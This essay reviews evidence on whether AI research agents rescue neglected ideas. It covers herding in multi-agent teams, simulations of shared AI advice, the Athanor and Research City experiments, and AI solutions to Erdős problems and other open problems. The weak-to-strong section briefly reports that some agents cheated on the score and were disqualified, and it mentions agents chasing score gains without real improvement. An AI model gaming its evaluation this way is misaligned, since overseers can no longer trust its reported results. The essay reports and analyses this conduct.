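Extrapolation has its own risks. In 1998, LeNet-5's error rates with and without distorted copies in its training data differed by 0.15 percentage points, and each was uncertain by about 0.1, so a curve fitted to a few such results could easily have the wrong slope. Curves can also flatten at larger scales. A method also has to work somewhat before anyone can measure how it improves. A deep network whose starting weights were too small might have had a flat curve in 1995, giving researchers a reason to drop it.

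## What happens when many AI agents share their results

An experiment's score has wider effects once other agents can see it. If one of a thousand agents tests a neglected idea and posts a poor result to a shared list, most of the others probably won't try the idea, though they might have if the result had stayed private. But sharing also helps agents avoid repeating each other's work, and it can spread a useful trick to all of them within hours.

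### Why agents crowd together

Agents that run on the same model tend to start with the same guesses. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 to turn a small, raw language model into a useful assistant, using only public data. Within an hour, all four had picked the same main source from 447 available datasets. It was a collection of long worked-out answers, and it supplied 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first training mixture. The agents could read one another's files, but they had not yet exchanged any notes or models. The dataset may well have been a good choice, but no agent ever compared it with another dataset under otherwise identical conditions.

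A visible ranking pushes agents toward similar work. *Agora* (2026) points out that agents who build on the best-scoring result so far all make the same choice, so the shared record fills up with variations on one idea.

Copying also takes less time than exploring. In the Athanor experiment, each agent's first full round of training took between 4.4 and 8.5 hours, but an agent could instead fetch a finished model from a teammate. After 36 hours, one agent noticed that all the team's models depended on the same dataset, and it trained a new line of models on other data. The new line scored about 55 when the team's best model scored about 62, and combining the two made the best model worse at logic puzzles, so the agent dropped the new line. The slow start was again a problem, because the new line was competing with models that the team had been improving for a day and a half.

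Copying can be the best choice for each agent and still be bad for the group. Suppose that building on the leader reliably gives a score of 70, while an untried approach gives 90 one time in ten and 50 otherwise. The untried approach averages only 54, so an agent maximizing its own expected score copies the leader. If nine agents all do this, the group's best result is 70. If one copies and the other eight each try something different, at least one of the eight succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, and the group's best result averages 81.

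This argument for exploring is weaker when good ideas are rare. If only one untried approach in 100 succeeds, the group's best result averages 71.5. The eight explorers might have added more than those 1.5 points by helping improve the leading approach.

Keeping agents apart doesn't solve the problem either. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), eight agents worked independently on the same research task. They settled into five "idea basins", or groups of similar ideas, and stayed there. Some runs levelled off at much lower scores than others, even with much more computing. Isolation preserved some variety, but an agent stuck with a poor idea would have gained from seeing what the others had found.

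### Researchers who all ask the same AI

O’Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, used a simulation to study when shared advice harms a research community. Each of 100 simulated researchers has an approach that consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a certain tool. This allows 2²⁰, or about a million, different approaches. In the standard version of such a model, the value of an approach is the average of 20 contributions,

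F = (1/20) Σ fᵢ,

where fᵢ depends on choice i and on five of the other choices. Changing one choice therefore alters about six contributions, and may improve some while making others worse. The result is a "rugged landscape" with many separate peaks. A researcher on a low peak finds that no single change helps, although a much better combination exists elsewhere. Deep networks and large datasets were such a combination during the kernel era.

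In one round out of four, a researcher looks at her contacts' approaches and copies the best one if it beats her own. In the other rounds, she experiments by changing one choice at random. Some researchers can also ask an AI for advice about four of the 20 choices. A shared AI passes on those four choices from one of the most successful researchers. A personalised AI tries all 16 combinations of them and recommends the one that works best with the rest of the researcher's approach. Asking the AI replaces some of the learning from contacts in one version of the simulation, and some of the researcher's own experiments in the other.

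The shared AI did badly in the long run. When it replaced learning from contacts, the community improved quickly and then got stuck on a mediocre approach. When it replaced experiments, the community did worse than all the other communities at every setting. Any two researchers who used the AI disagreed on about half of their choices at the start, and this share fell faster than in a community without AI.

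The personalised AI had more mixed effects, which depended on how often researchers asked for advice:

| What the AI replaces | Chance of asking the AI instead | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from contacts | 25% | The community did best when everyone had a personalised AI |
| Learning from contacts | 75% | A mixed community, in which half had the AI, did best |
| Own experiments | 25% | Giving everyone the AI was best, but only slightly better than giving it to half |
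| Own experiments | 75% | The mixed community did best, and even having no AI was better than giving it to everyone |

How researchers spend their rounds explains the last row. Without AI, they spend 75% of their rounds on experiments. If they ask the AI in three quarters of those rounds, they spend only 19% on experiments. The AI's advice is valuable early on, but later it usually adds nothing, and asking for it still uses up a round. In the mixed community, the AI users find good approaches quickly, while the others keep experimenting and share their results.

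Part of this harm arises because the simulated researchers keep asking the AI at the same rate after its advice has stopped helping, which real researchers would probably notice. O'Brien and colleagues also found that frequent use of a personalised AI became beneficial on a much more rugged landscape, where each contribution depended on ten other choices. The success of mixed communities is still worrying for fully automated research, because it depended on members who did not use the AI. A workforce of identical copies would have no such members unless someone made some copies work differently.

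### Nine agents with and without different starting points

Anthropic tested this with real agents in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open problem: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. This resembles the future problem of people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. The agents tried to maximise the performance gap recovered,

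PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

The agents worked in separate environments but shared their findings and code. Each agent in the directed team began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight than others. The undirected team received no suggestions.

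To measure how far the agents spread out, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' choices at each moment,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Entropy in bits is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it, as *Agora* does, into an effective number of ideas, 2^H. Nine agents could be distributed like this:

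| Agents in each family | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 7, 2 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 1.58 | 3 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.88 | 3.7 |
| 1 in each of nine families | 3.17 | 9 |

Like other measures of variety, entropy does not show whether any of the methods is neglected.

The undirected team's agents quickly converged on a few directions, such as self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself. This convergence is called *entropy collapse*. The directed team kept exploring a wider range of directions, improved faster and finished with a higher PGR, reaching 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the undirected team reached almost three times the human baseline of 0.23, so its best PGR was a little under 0.69. Two researchers had set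 that baseline by spending seven days tuning four existing methods.

Herding therefore kept the undirected team from achieving a good part of the possible gain, but the team still did far better than the two researchers. The comparison involved just one team of each kind and one dataset, so luck may explain some of the difference. The suggestions could also have helped by hinting at what was promising, which would mean that variety mattered less. Such hints seem unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

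One of the stranger ideas, called overlap density, keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best match how the strong model already groups them internally. It reached a PGR of 0.75. This is some of the best evidence so far for the rescue hypothesis, since the agents got good results from directions that the experts doubted. It doesn't show that the agents would have chosen these directions themselves.

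The scores probably overstate how good the methods are. The agents could submit as many answers as they liked, so they could keep the luckiest runs. Some also found ways to cheat, which Anthropic detected and disqualified. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a related danger, in which an agent limits itself to changes that reliably raise the score, even when they don't really improve the system. The best method from the April experiment did carry over to mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, and to coding, with 0.47. The second-best worked on mathematics but made coding results worse.

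Anthropic also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they implemented the method poorly, and one method is too few to judge the rest. They also report that directions involving reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, mostly failed on the small models in the experiment but might work on more capable ones. If these are scale-dependent innovations, a leaderboard for small models would have drawn the agents away from the ideas that matter most for large ones.

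### When a narrow search is enough

A follow-up experiment suggests a different conclusion about how much variety matters. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten known faults of language models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents in each team shared a literature survey, a forum and a leaderboard.

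The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and one kind of training dominated the work on each fault. To make the model give in less to mistaken beliefs, 98% of the methods trained it on better answers that it had written itself. To reduce power-seeking, 95% used preference training. Chen and colleagues trace this to whichever approach dominated the literature, as the amplification hypothesis would predict. But the teams that explored more widely did not get better scores. Giving each of the five agents different starting ideas, supplied by human researchers, did not help either.

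The forum may have helped, even though it could have encouraged copying. When Chen and colleagues ran the agents without it on one fault, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 23.3% with the forum. They ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence.

The most likely reason the results differ is that the teams faced different kinds of problem. In the April experiment, most existing methods had a PGR of only about 0.2, so a team that stayed close to the literature had little to build on. For the ten known faults, some published methods already worked fairly well. Herding does little harm unless a neglected approach is much better than the popular one, which is hard to know in advance. The newer model may also have needed less direction. Its agents showed some flexibility, switching to preference training on two of the faults once it began to score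 higher.

The Athanor team also did well despite its narrow choice of data. In 104 hours, it raised the raw model's score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 scored by the assistant that the model's developer had released. On a second set of questions that the agents did not know about, the team's model scored 48.2 and the developer's assistant scored 47.9. Sharing contributed a lot to this. The best model that a single agent had trained on its own scored 61.7, and merging models from several agents raised this to 65.5. After the first 21 hours, every new record combined the work of more than one agent.

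One agent also made a change that all four agents had adopted within six hours of its first use. The agent's model kept getting stuck in repetitive loops during tests, and further training did not fix this because the practice answers rarely contained such loops. The agent therefore changed how the model generated a quarter of its practice answers. Together with a better set of practice problems, this raised the score from 49.7 to 57.3.

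Agents that shared their results might have adopted rectified units and larger starting weights just as fast. Sharing would not help an approach that starts out behind, because the same scores that lead agents to adopt a quick fix would also lead them all to ignore a slow starter.

The Athanor team's best score reached about 60 by the end of the first day but rose only about seven points over the next three. Zhou and colleagues think one reason for the slowdown is that all the leading models descended from the choice of data made in the first hour, so merging them combined very similar models. They suggest that a team of agents built on different underlying models might converge less. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) provides some support for this. Over thousands of experiments, agents based on Claude and on Gemini came to specialise in different parts of the search.

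### A society of 936 agents

Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues studied sharing in a much larger group and published the results in November 2026 as "A Society of AI Scientists". *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the project. For twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories posted studies to a common server and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they set up themselves. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People chose the research topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers.

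In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring. This supports the idea that a leaderboard itself causes herding, in addition to the similar guesses agents make because they share a model.

The agents worked on continual learning more than on any other subject. This is the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. The project compared 125 of their studies with 166 human papers on the same subject from major conferences:

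| | Agent studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one | 11% | 76% |

In most of their studies, the agents only diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves. When agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field could use.

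The comparison puts the agent studies at a disadvantage, because conferences select papers partly for novelty and for beating existing methods, and nobody had selected the agent studies this way. The project also compared 202 agent studies with human preprints from the same months, which had not needed a conference's approval. On a ten-point scale, two judge models rated the agent studies only 0.39 points lower for novelty and 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour. These ratings are also somewhat suspect, because elsewhere in the project 21 versions of a judge that read only the text all failed a simple check involving scrambled words. The real gap in novelty is probably between the gaps found in the two comparisons.

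Sharing did not lead the society's agents to build much on each other's work. Their chains of citations, in which one study cites another that cites a third, were no deeper than chance would produce. In Athanor, by contrast, every new model by the end contained the training of all four agents. The Athanor agents had a common goal and score, so they could tell whose work was worth using, while the society's agents studied many different questions and had no such guide.

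The society did keep a record of failed ideas, which human science rarely does well. Once the agents got as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, they cited both equally often. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Such a record could help a neglected idea, because a later agent could see what had gone wrong and try something else.

The agents often misread their failures. Among 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. Such a mistake does more damage when other agents can read it. Suppose a good idea has an even chance of showing a benefit in a small experiment. If ten agents test it independently, the chance that all ten miss the benefit is about one in 1,000. If only the first agent tests it and the other nine accept the result, the chance is one in two.

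### Research City

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a still larger system called Research City. About ten thousand AI researchers have worked in it. A few hundred of them are principal investigators, who belong to laboratories and apply for computing time. Three judge models score every proposal, one on its method, one on whether the work is worth the resources it would use, and one on whether it is bold enough to be an interesting bet. A human "mayor" invites proposals and sets budgets, but doesn't tell any laboratory what to study.

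The boldness judge gave scores about twelve points lower than the other two, on a 100-point scale. Asaria and colleagues say that either bold proposals were rare or the judge was too strict, and they haven't yet tested which. A low average would not by itself put bold ideas at a disadvantage, because taking twelve points off every proposal would leave the ranking the same. The ranking would change if the gap between the judge's scores for bold and timid proposals were wider than the gap between the other judges' scores for good and bad methods, which can't be determined from the average.

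The mayor first asked the laboratories to improve pretraining, the initial stage of a language model's training, without naming a technique. After reading the literature, the laboratories proposed to study model growth, which means training a small model and then building a larger one from it instead of starting from scratch. The society's work converged on this idea. Both the agents' own preferences and the mayor's later requests contributed to this. The mayor wrote each of those requests in response to the laboratories' papers, so the early interest in growth influenced what was funded next. When the mayor later issued a request with no set direction, the laboratories also proposed unrelated topics.

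Convergence helped because several laboratories checked the same claim. One of the first had found a small gain from growth, but could not say whether the compute used to train the small model should count. Another laboratory, not involved in the early work, rebuilt the experiment and counted that compute. Its grown model had 17% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, than a model trained from scratch, so it could reach the same quality with about 30% less compute. Other laboratories also tested the claim, and they did not all agree.

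Growing neural networks is an old idea. Around 1990, Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere introduced cascade-correlation, which adds units to a network one by one during training. In 2015, Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens presented Net2Net, which copies what a trained network has learned into a larger one. Others later tried similar methods on language models. Judging by what AI companies publish, growth does not appear to have become the usual way to train large models. It is better described as a minority interest than a forgotten idea, since the agents found it by reading the literature.

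Research City's agents crowded onto one direction that most human researchers had passed over. If the 30% saving holds up, they will have made a modest rescue despite herding. A high consensus share among AI researchers would then harm neglected ideas less than the amplification hypothesis suggests, because the agents' favourite need not be the same as the human field's. The other neglected ideas would still have very few researchers.

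## Recovering forgotten results and attempting unattended problems

Research City's agents found model growth by reading papers that had been available for years. Even without original ideas, an AI workforce could rescue many neglected ones by searching the literature for results that people have forgotten or never connected. It could also try every problem on a long list, including the ones nobody was working on. Mathematics provides the best evidence on both.

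### Connecting two separate literatures

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed that published papers can together point to a discovery nobody has made. He found 25 biomedical articles on how fish oil in the diet changes the blood, and 34 on how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up. The two groups did not cite each other. Together, they implied that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which nobody had suggested in print. Researchers now call this kind of search *literature-based discovery*.

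In a later letter, Swanson pointed to a trial at Albany Medical College that supported the idea. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that doctors randomly gave 32 patients fish oil or olive oil capsules, without patients or doctors knowing which. The doctors concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold and delay the spasms. The trial was small, and the doctors may have had the idea independently, in which case Swanson's method predicted their research but did not cause it.

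Researchers had studied both fish oil and Raynaud's but had neglected the combination. Combinations are easy to neglect because a science with 10,000 topics has almost 50 million pairs, and no one can read about both topics in more than a few of them. A language model has at least been trained on much of the writing about both. In 2006, a search like Swanson's might have linked the papers on programming graphics chips to those on training neural networks, since both involve many simple calculations done at once. But such a search yields only a hypothesis. Testing Swanson's took a clinical trial, and testing this one would have required someone to train a large network.

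### Solutions that mathematicians had forgotten

In mathematics, a search for forgotten results can turn up a finished proof. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the English mathematician Thomas Bloom found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten, so in 2023 he started listing them on a website. The site's label "open" roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one, according to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026).

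Language models turned out to be better at this search. At the end of October 2025, the website listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the website had not marked as solved, and significant partial progress on ten more. They add that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on problems already solved.

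Some of the solutions were well hidden. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have realised this. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), problem 397 was nearly the same as a question China used in 2012 to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

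Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* explains why such solutions are hard to find. Solving an obscure Erdős problem usually has no wider consequences, so the result is rarely worth sending to a journal, and later papers rarely cite it. Some of the proofs that models have found do not mention Erdős, so a search for his name would miss them.

The same kind of search could help recover forgotten methods. In 1981 it could have found Werbos's thesis on backpropagation before Hinton, Rumelhart and Williams reinvented it, though they might still have dropped the method after one disappointing test.

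### Seven hundred problems in a week

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran an agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. The agent checked its own answers and kept those that looked right, and mathematicians graded what was left:

| Stage | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| The agent attempted the problem | 700 |
| It judged its answer potentially correct | 212 |
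| People could clearly grade the answer as right or wrong | 200 |
| The answer was technically correct | 63 |
| It also addressed the question as Erdős had meant it | 13 |
| As far as anyone could tell, the solution was new | 4 |

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers addressed misread or badly stated questions, and were often trivial. In five of the 13 real successes, the agent found a published solution. In another four, it worked out a solution and people later found an older one. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism" in such cases, because the model may have absorbed the older argument during training. The remaining four solutions were new, but two of them covered only one part of a multi-part problem. The team's experts thought that none of the four would make a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of a student exercise.

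Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult. The right expert could easily have solved nearly all of them, but experts have limited time. AI could speed up work held back by a lack of attention. This is very close to the rescue hypothesis.

However, the conclusion covers only 13 problems, less than 2% of those attempted. An agent from late 2025 could solve only fairly easy problems, so any open problem it solved was bound to look neglected. The other 687 may have been too hard for it, and people have probably tried and failed to solve many of them. So the sweep shows that obscurity kept some problems open, but it provides little evidence of how many.

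Later efforts have done better. When Feng and colleagues wrote their paper, Bloom's website listed 483 problems as solved. By early August 2026 it listed 565, according to Quanta Magazine. The pace had more than doubled, with 82 more in roughly half a year compared with 111 in the 20 months before September 2025. However, people solved some of the 82 without AI, and some may have been new entries on the list.

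Attempting large numbers of open problems is also becoming affordable. In May 2026, another DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem attempted. If each attempt cost $300, the total was about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. A mathematics department would hesitate to pay that for a minor result, but the price should fall.

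Human attention is still a constraint. Feng and colleagues' agent could attempt problems that too few people were working on, but the team needed people to check its answers. The slowest step was finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether the problem was the one Erdős had intended. The team's count of new solutions fell from nine to four as people found older ones.

A problem's reputation for difficulty can also limit a model's progress on it. Barreto and his friend Liam Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem when they told it the problem was unsolved. They learned to mislead it into treating the problem as easier than it was. If an agent in 2000 had read in the literature that deep networks could not be trained, it might also have put little effort into training them.

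### Questions that nobody had time for

Most unattended problems are not on a famous list. Timothy Gowers, a leading mathematician, points out that papers in combinatorics often introduce a new quantity and raise so many questions about it that the author could not spend even a week on each. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) describes trying the model on questions from one such paper, by Mel Nathanson. Nathanson seemed a good choice because he has often taken an interest in problems before they became fashionable.

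One question concerned the sums formed by adding every pair of numbers in a set of k whole numbers, including each number to itself. The number of distinct sums can be anything from 2k − 1 to k(k + 1)/2. Nathanson had shown that sets with numbers no larger than 2ᵏ − 1 are enough to produce every size in this range, and asked whether smaller numbers would be enough. The model took 17 minutes to find a construction in which the largest number grows only like k². For k = 20, this reduces the limit from over a million to the hundreds or thousands.

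The improvement was simple. Nathanson's construction in effect used the powers of 2, which have the property that no two different pairs have the same sum. Mathematicians have long known of much more compact sets with this property, and the model used one of those. Gowers thinks Nathanson missed this because it becomes obvious only once someone describes the construction differently.

The model then spent less than two hours on a harder version and produced what Gowers considers a perfectly reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis. It relied heavily on earlier work by Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student, who judged the model's central new idea to be clever and, as far as he could tell, completely original. So not all of these questions were trivial, and a problem that takes some ingenuity to solve can still go unattended.

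People still chose the questions in this case, but they no longer always have to. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) describes AutoMath, a publicly available program that continually searches for open problems, queues and attempts them, and records each attempt. These records might help a later, more capable model continue from where an earlier one failed.

### The famous problems

AI has solved many of the problems people cared about most as well as obscure ones, so its successes don't suggest that it mainly picks up what people have left undone. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

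Neglect cannot explain why such problems were open, because very able people had spent whole careers on them. A lack of ability must have mattered more than a lack of attention. This makes the successes on obscure problems weaker evidence for the rescue hypothesis. A workforce that can solve the hardest problems in a field will also solve many neglected ones, but far more because it is better at mathematics than because it is willing to work on what others ignore.

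Successes on famous problems also cannot show how well AI models do on neglected ones. Finding out would require giving the same model well-known and obscure problems of equal difficulty, and publishing the failures too. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* offers a fixed collection of open problems partly because a list of successes does not show how many problems the models failed to solve.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that 63% of the 372 were fully solved. The proofs cover 90 of the 500 problems that AI models rank as the top open problems in mathematics. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost about the same, the whole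 effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, which a large AI company can easily afford.

Herding matters much less at these prices, because a laboratory that can afford to attempt every problem does not have to choose between popular and unpopular ones. Even a strong preference for famous problems would only change the order in which it attempted them. OpenAI still had to choose its 4,000 problems, and in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complains that the company had not shared how it selected them.

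### A short answer that people had missed

The Jacobian conjecture shows how a simple answer can go unnoticed even when a problem gets plenty of attention. It is about maps that use polynomials, such as x²y + 3z, to turn one point into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, the map sends points that are close enough together to different places. The conjecture was that another polynomial map can always undo such a map, so that no two points anywhere end up in the same place.

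On 20 July 2026, Alpöge announced that this was false in three dimensions. The question had come from Akhil Mathew, and Claude Fable did work leading to the answer, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The counterexample sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

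y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm where these three points go in a few minutes, and several computer verifications of the whole result appeared on the day of the announcement.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it, as Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). A map of this kind consists of three polynomials of degree seven in three variables. Each has up to 120 coefficients to adjust, or 360 in total, but about 1,300 coefficients in the determinant have to cancel out for it to be constant. A blind search would therefore have been very unlikely to succeed.

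Mathematicians later found a more natural explanation. A cubic polynomial with three different linear factors, L₁L₂L₃, can be split into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways: L₁ times L₂L₃, L₂ times L₁L₃, or L₃ times L₁L₂. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. Nearby pairs have different products as long as the linear and quadratic parts have no root in common. Surprisingly, a suitable slice of this multiplication map can be rewritten as a map from ordinary three-dimensional space to itself.

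Much of this is familiar algebra, and a person could have found it decades earlier. Mathematicians had not neglected the problem, but they may have neglected the possibility that the conjecture was false. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) describes counterexamples like this one as refuting statements that people had been trying to prove. Nobody knows how many had seriously looked for a counterexample. An AI could try both to prove and to disprove a conjecture without risking a career on the wrong choice.

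### Whether the proofs use unfashionable methods

The unit distance problem is the clearest case of a field overlooking a method. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and most mathematicians believed his conjecture about the maximum. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved it with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant area that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, people were using related techniques on other problems.

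OpenAI's October results include similar cases. One is a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The problem had remained open because nobody could find the right kind of formula to pick out the whole numbers from the fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's proof that no such algorithm exists does not need that formula. The mathematician Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that he had recognised one of his own specialised tricks in two of the solutions. The trick borrows a construction from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave on average over a long time. He had found it useful a few times, but he said the two problems where the model used it "could not be farther apart".

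Others see less originality. Barreto stresses that the solutions he helped to obtain closely followed earlier human arguments. Before the autumn's results, Epoch AI judged that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques instead of developing new theory. In August, Gowers (2026) suggested in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that models succeed by very quickly trying many not very novel ideas until one works. He noticed that experts were often amazed at first, then decided that a suitable person with one small hint could have found the same argument.

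In the same essay, Gowers noted that nearly all of the most famous AI results up to then had been examples or counterexamples. This pattern no longer seems general. According to Leech and colleagues, only 78 of OpenAI's 372 October results were counterexamples.

A known technique can still be unfashionable. Sauer's trick was in print, but few people would have thought of using it on either problem. Nobody seems to have measured how common each method was in its field before the AI proof appeared, so there is no good estimate of how often the models use unpopular ones. The cases suggest that the models are good at applying methods from one area in another where people rarely use them.

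This makes models' habit of combining existing components look more useful than it did in the studies of research ideas. AlexNet also largely combined existing components. A model that tried many such combinations might have found it, if testing them had taken as little effort as checking a mathematical argument.

### Why rescue is easier in mathematics

Four conditions help AI to rescue neglected work in mathematics, and AI research meets them only in part:

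| Condition | Mathematics | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer is cheap | Often: a computer can verify a proof written in a formal language | Sometimes: a test score is quick to read, but a small test may not predict a large one |
| A failed attempt costs little | Yes: it uses no equipment except the computer running the model | Only for small experiments, since a large training run is expensive |
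| People have written the problems down | Yes, thousands of them | Partly: benchmarks list goals, but nobody has listed the neglected methods |
| A good answer is complete as soon as it appears | Yes: a proof does not have to improve before it counts | Rarely: a new method may begin behind an established one |

Even in mathematics, checking has limits. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But Feng and colleagues found that a formal check does not show whether someone has already published the result, or whether the question is the one people meant to ask.

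The last condition may matter most for neglected ideas. A correct proof settles the question immediately, even if other mathematicians dislike the method. The proof also doesn't have to be useful. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's October results, though he expects that people who understood the ideas would eventually find some. A company developing AI would probably drop a new training method that had no practical use yet, and might never learn what it could have become.

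A list of open problems also reflects what people already find interesting. Wilton describes these problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or even centuries. An AI that solved all of them would rescue unattended questions but would still miss any that nobody had asked. Gowers doubts that his experience in combinatorics carries over to areas where researchers start from a circle of ideas and see where it leads, because that work requires telling interesting observations from dull ones. Tang and Yang's agents also seldom posed new questions, although mathematics was the one field where the agents' ideas were as varied as people's.

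Some AI research does resemble mathematics in that its results are fairly easy to check. Examples include making a program run faster, proving that a training method converges and searching old papers for forgotten techniques. In 1995, agents could probably have found better starting weights and rectified units within weeks, but they could not have tested the resulting networks on anything like ImageNet.

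## How the use of AI changes what human scientists study

Fei-Fei Li and her team chose to build ImageNet when few of their colleagues saw the point. AI research agents depend on human choices of this kind, because people still set the budgets, design the tests and write most of the papers that models learn from. If working with AI changes what people study, the change will reach later models, whose proposals may then influence people again. This loop could turn a slight preference for popular ideas into a strong one.

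### A loop through papers, money and tests

Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, describe how the loop could operate through training text. Models learn the patterns in existing papers, researchers use the models to write papers with the same patterns, and later models learn from those papers. No individual researcher would notice, because each piece of help seems neutral and useful.

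The loop narrows research only if models exaggerate the preferences they learn. Let s be the favoured direction's share of the literature and a the share of new papers whose topics AI chooses. If one rival direction has the rest, and later training sharpens the model's preferences by a power γ, the next share is

s′ = (1 − a)s + a s^γ / (s^γ + (1 − s)^γ).

With γ = 1, the model copies the literature and s never changes. With γ = 2 and a = 50%, a direction that starts at 60% reaches 65% after one round and 85% after four. If AI chooses the topics of only 10% of the papers, the share after four rounds is 64%. A model with γ below 1 would spread research more evenly across directions. The formula assumes that people choose topics in the latest proportions and that each model is trained only on the latest papers, but real models are also trained on older ones.

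Researchers have measured only some parts of the loop:

| Possible influence | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Existing papers affect what models propose | Measured in many experiments |
| Papers written with AI affect what later models propose | Conjecture, as far as research ideas are concerned |
| Help from AI brings grant proposals closer to work that already has funding | Measured, but only as a correlation |
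| Grants affect what later models propose | Conjecture |
| Benchmarks affect what agents work on | Visible in single experiments, but not measured across a field |

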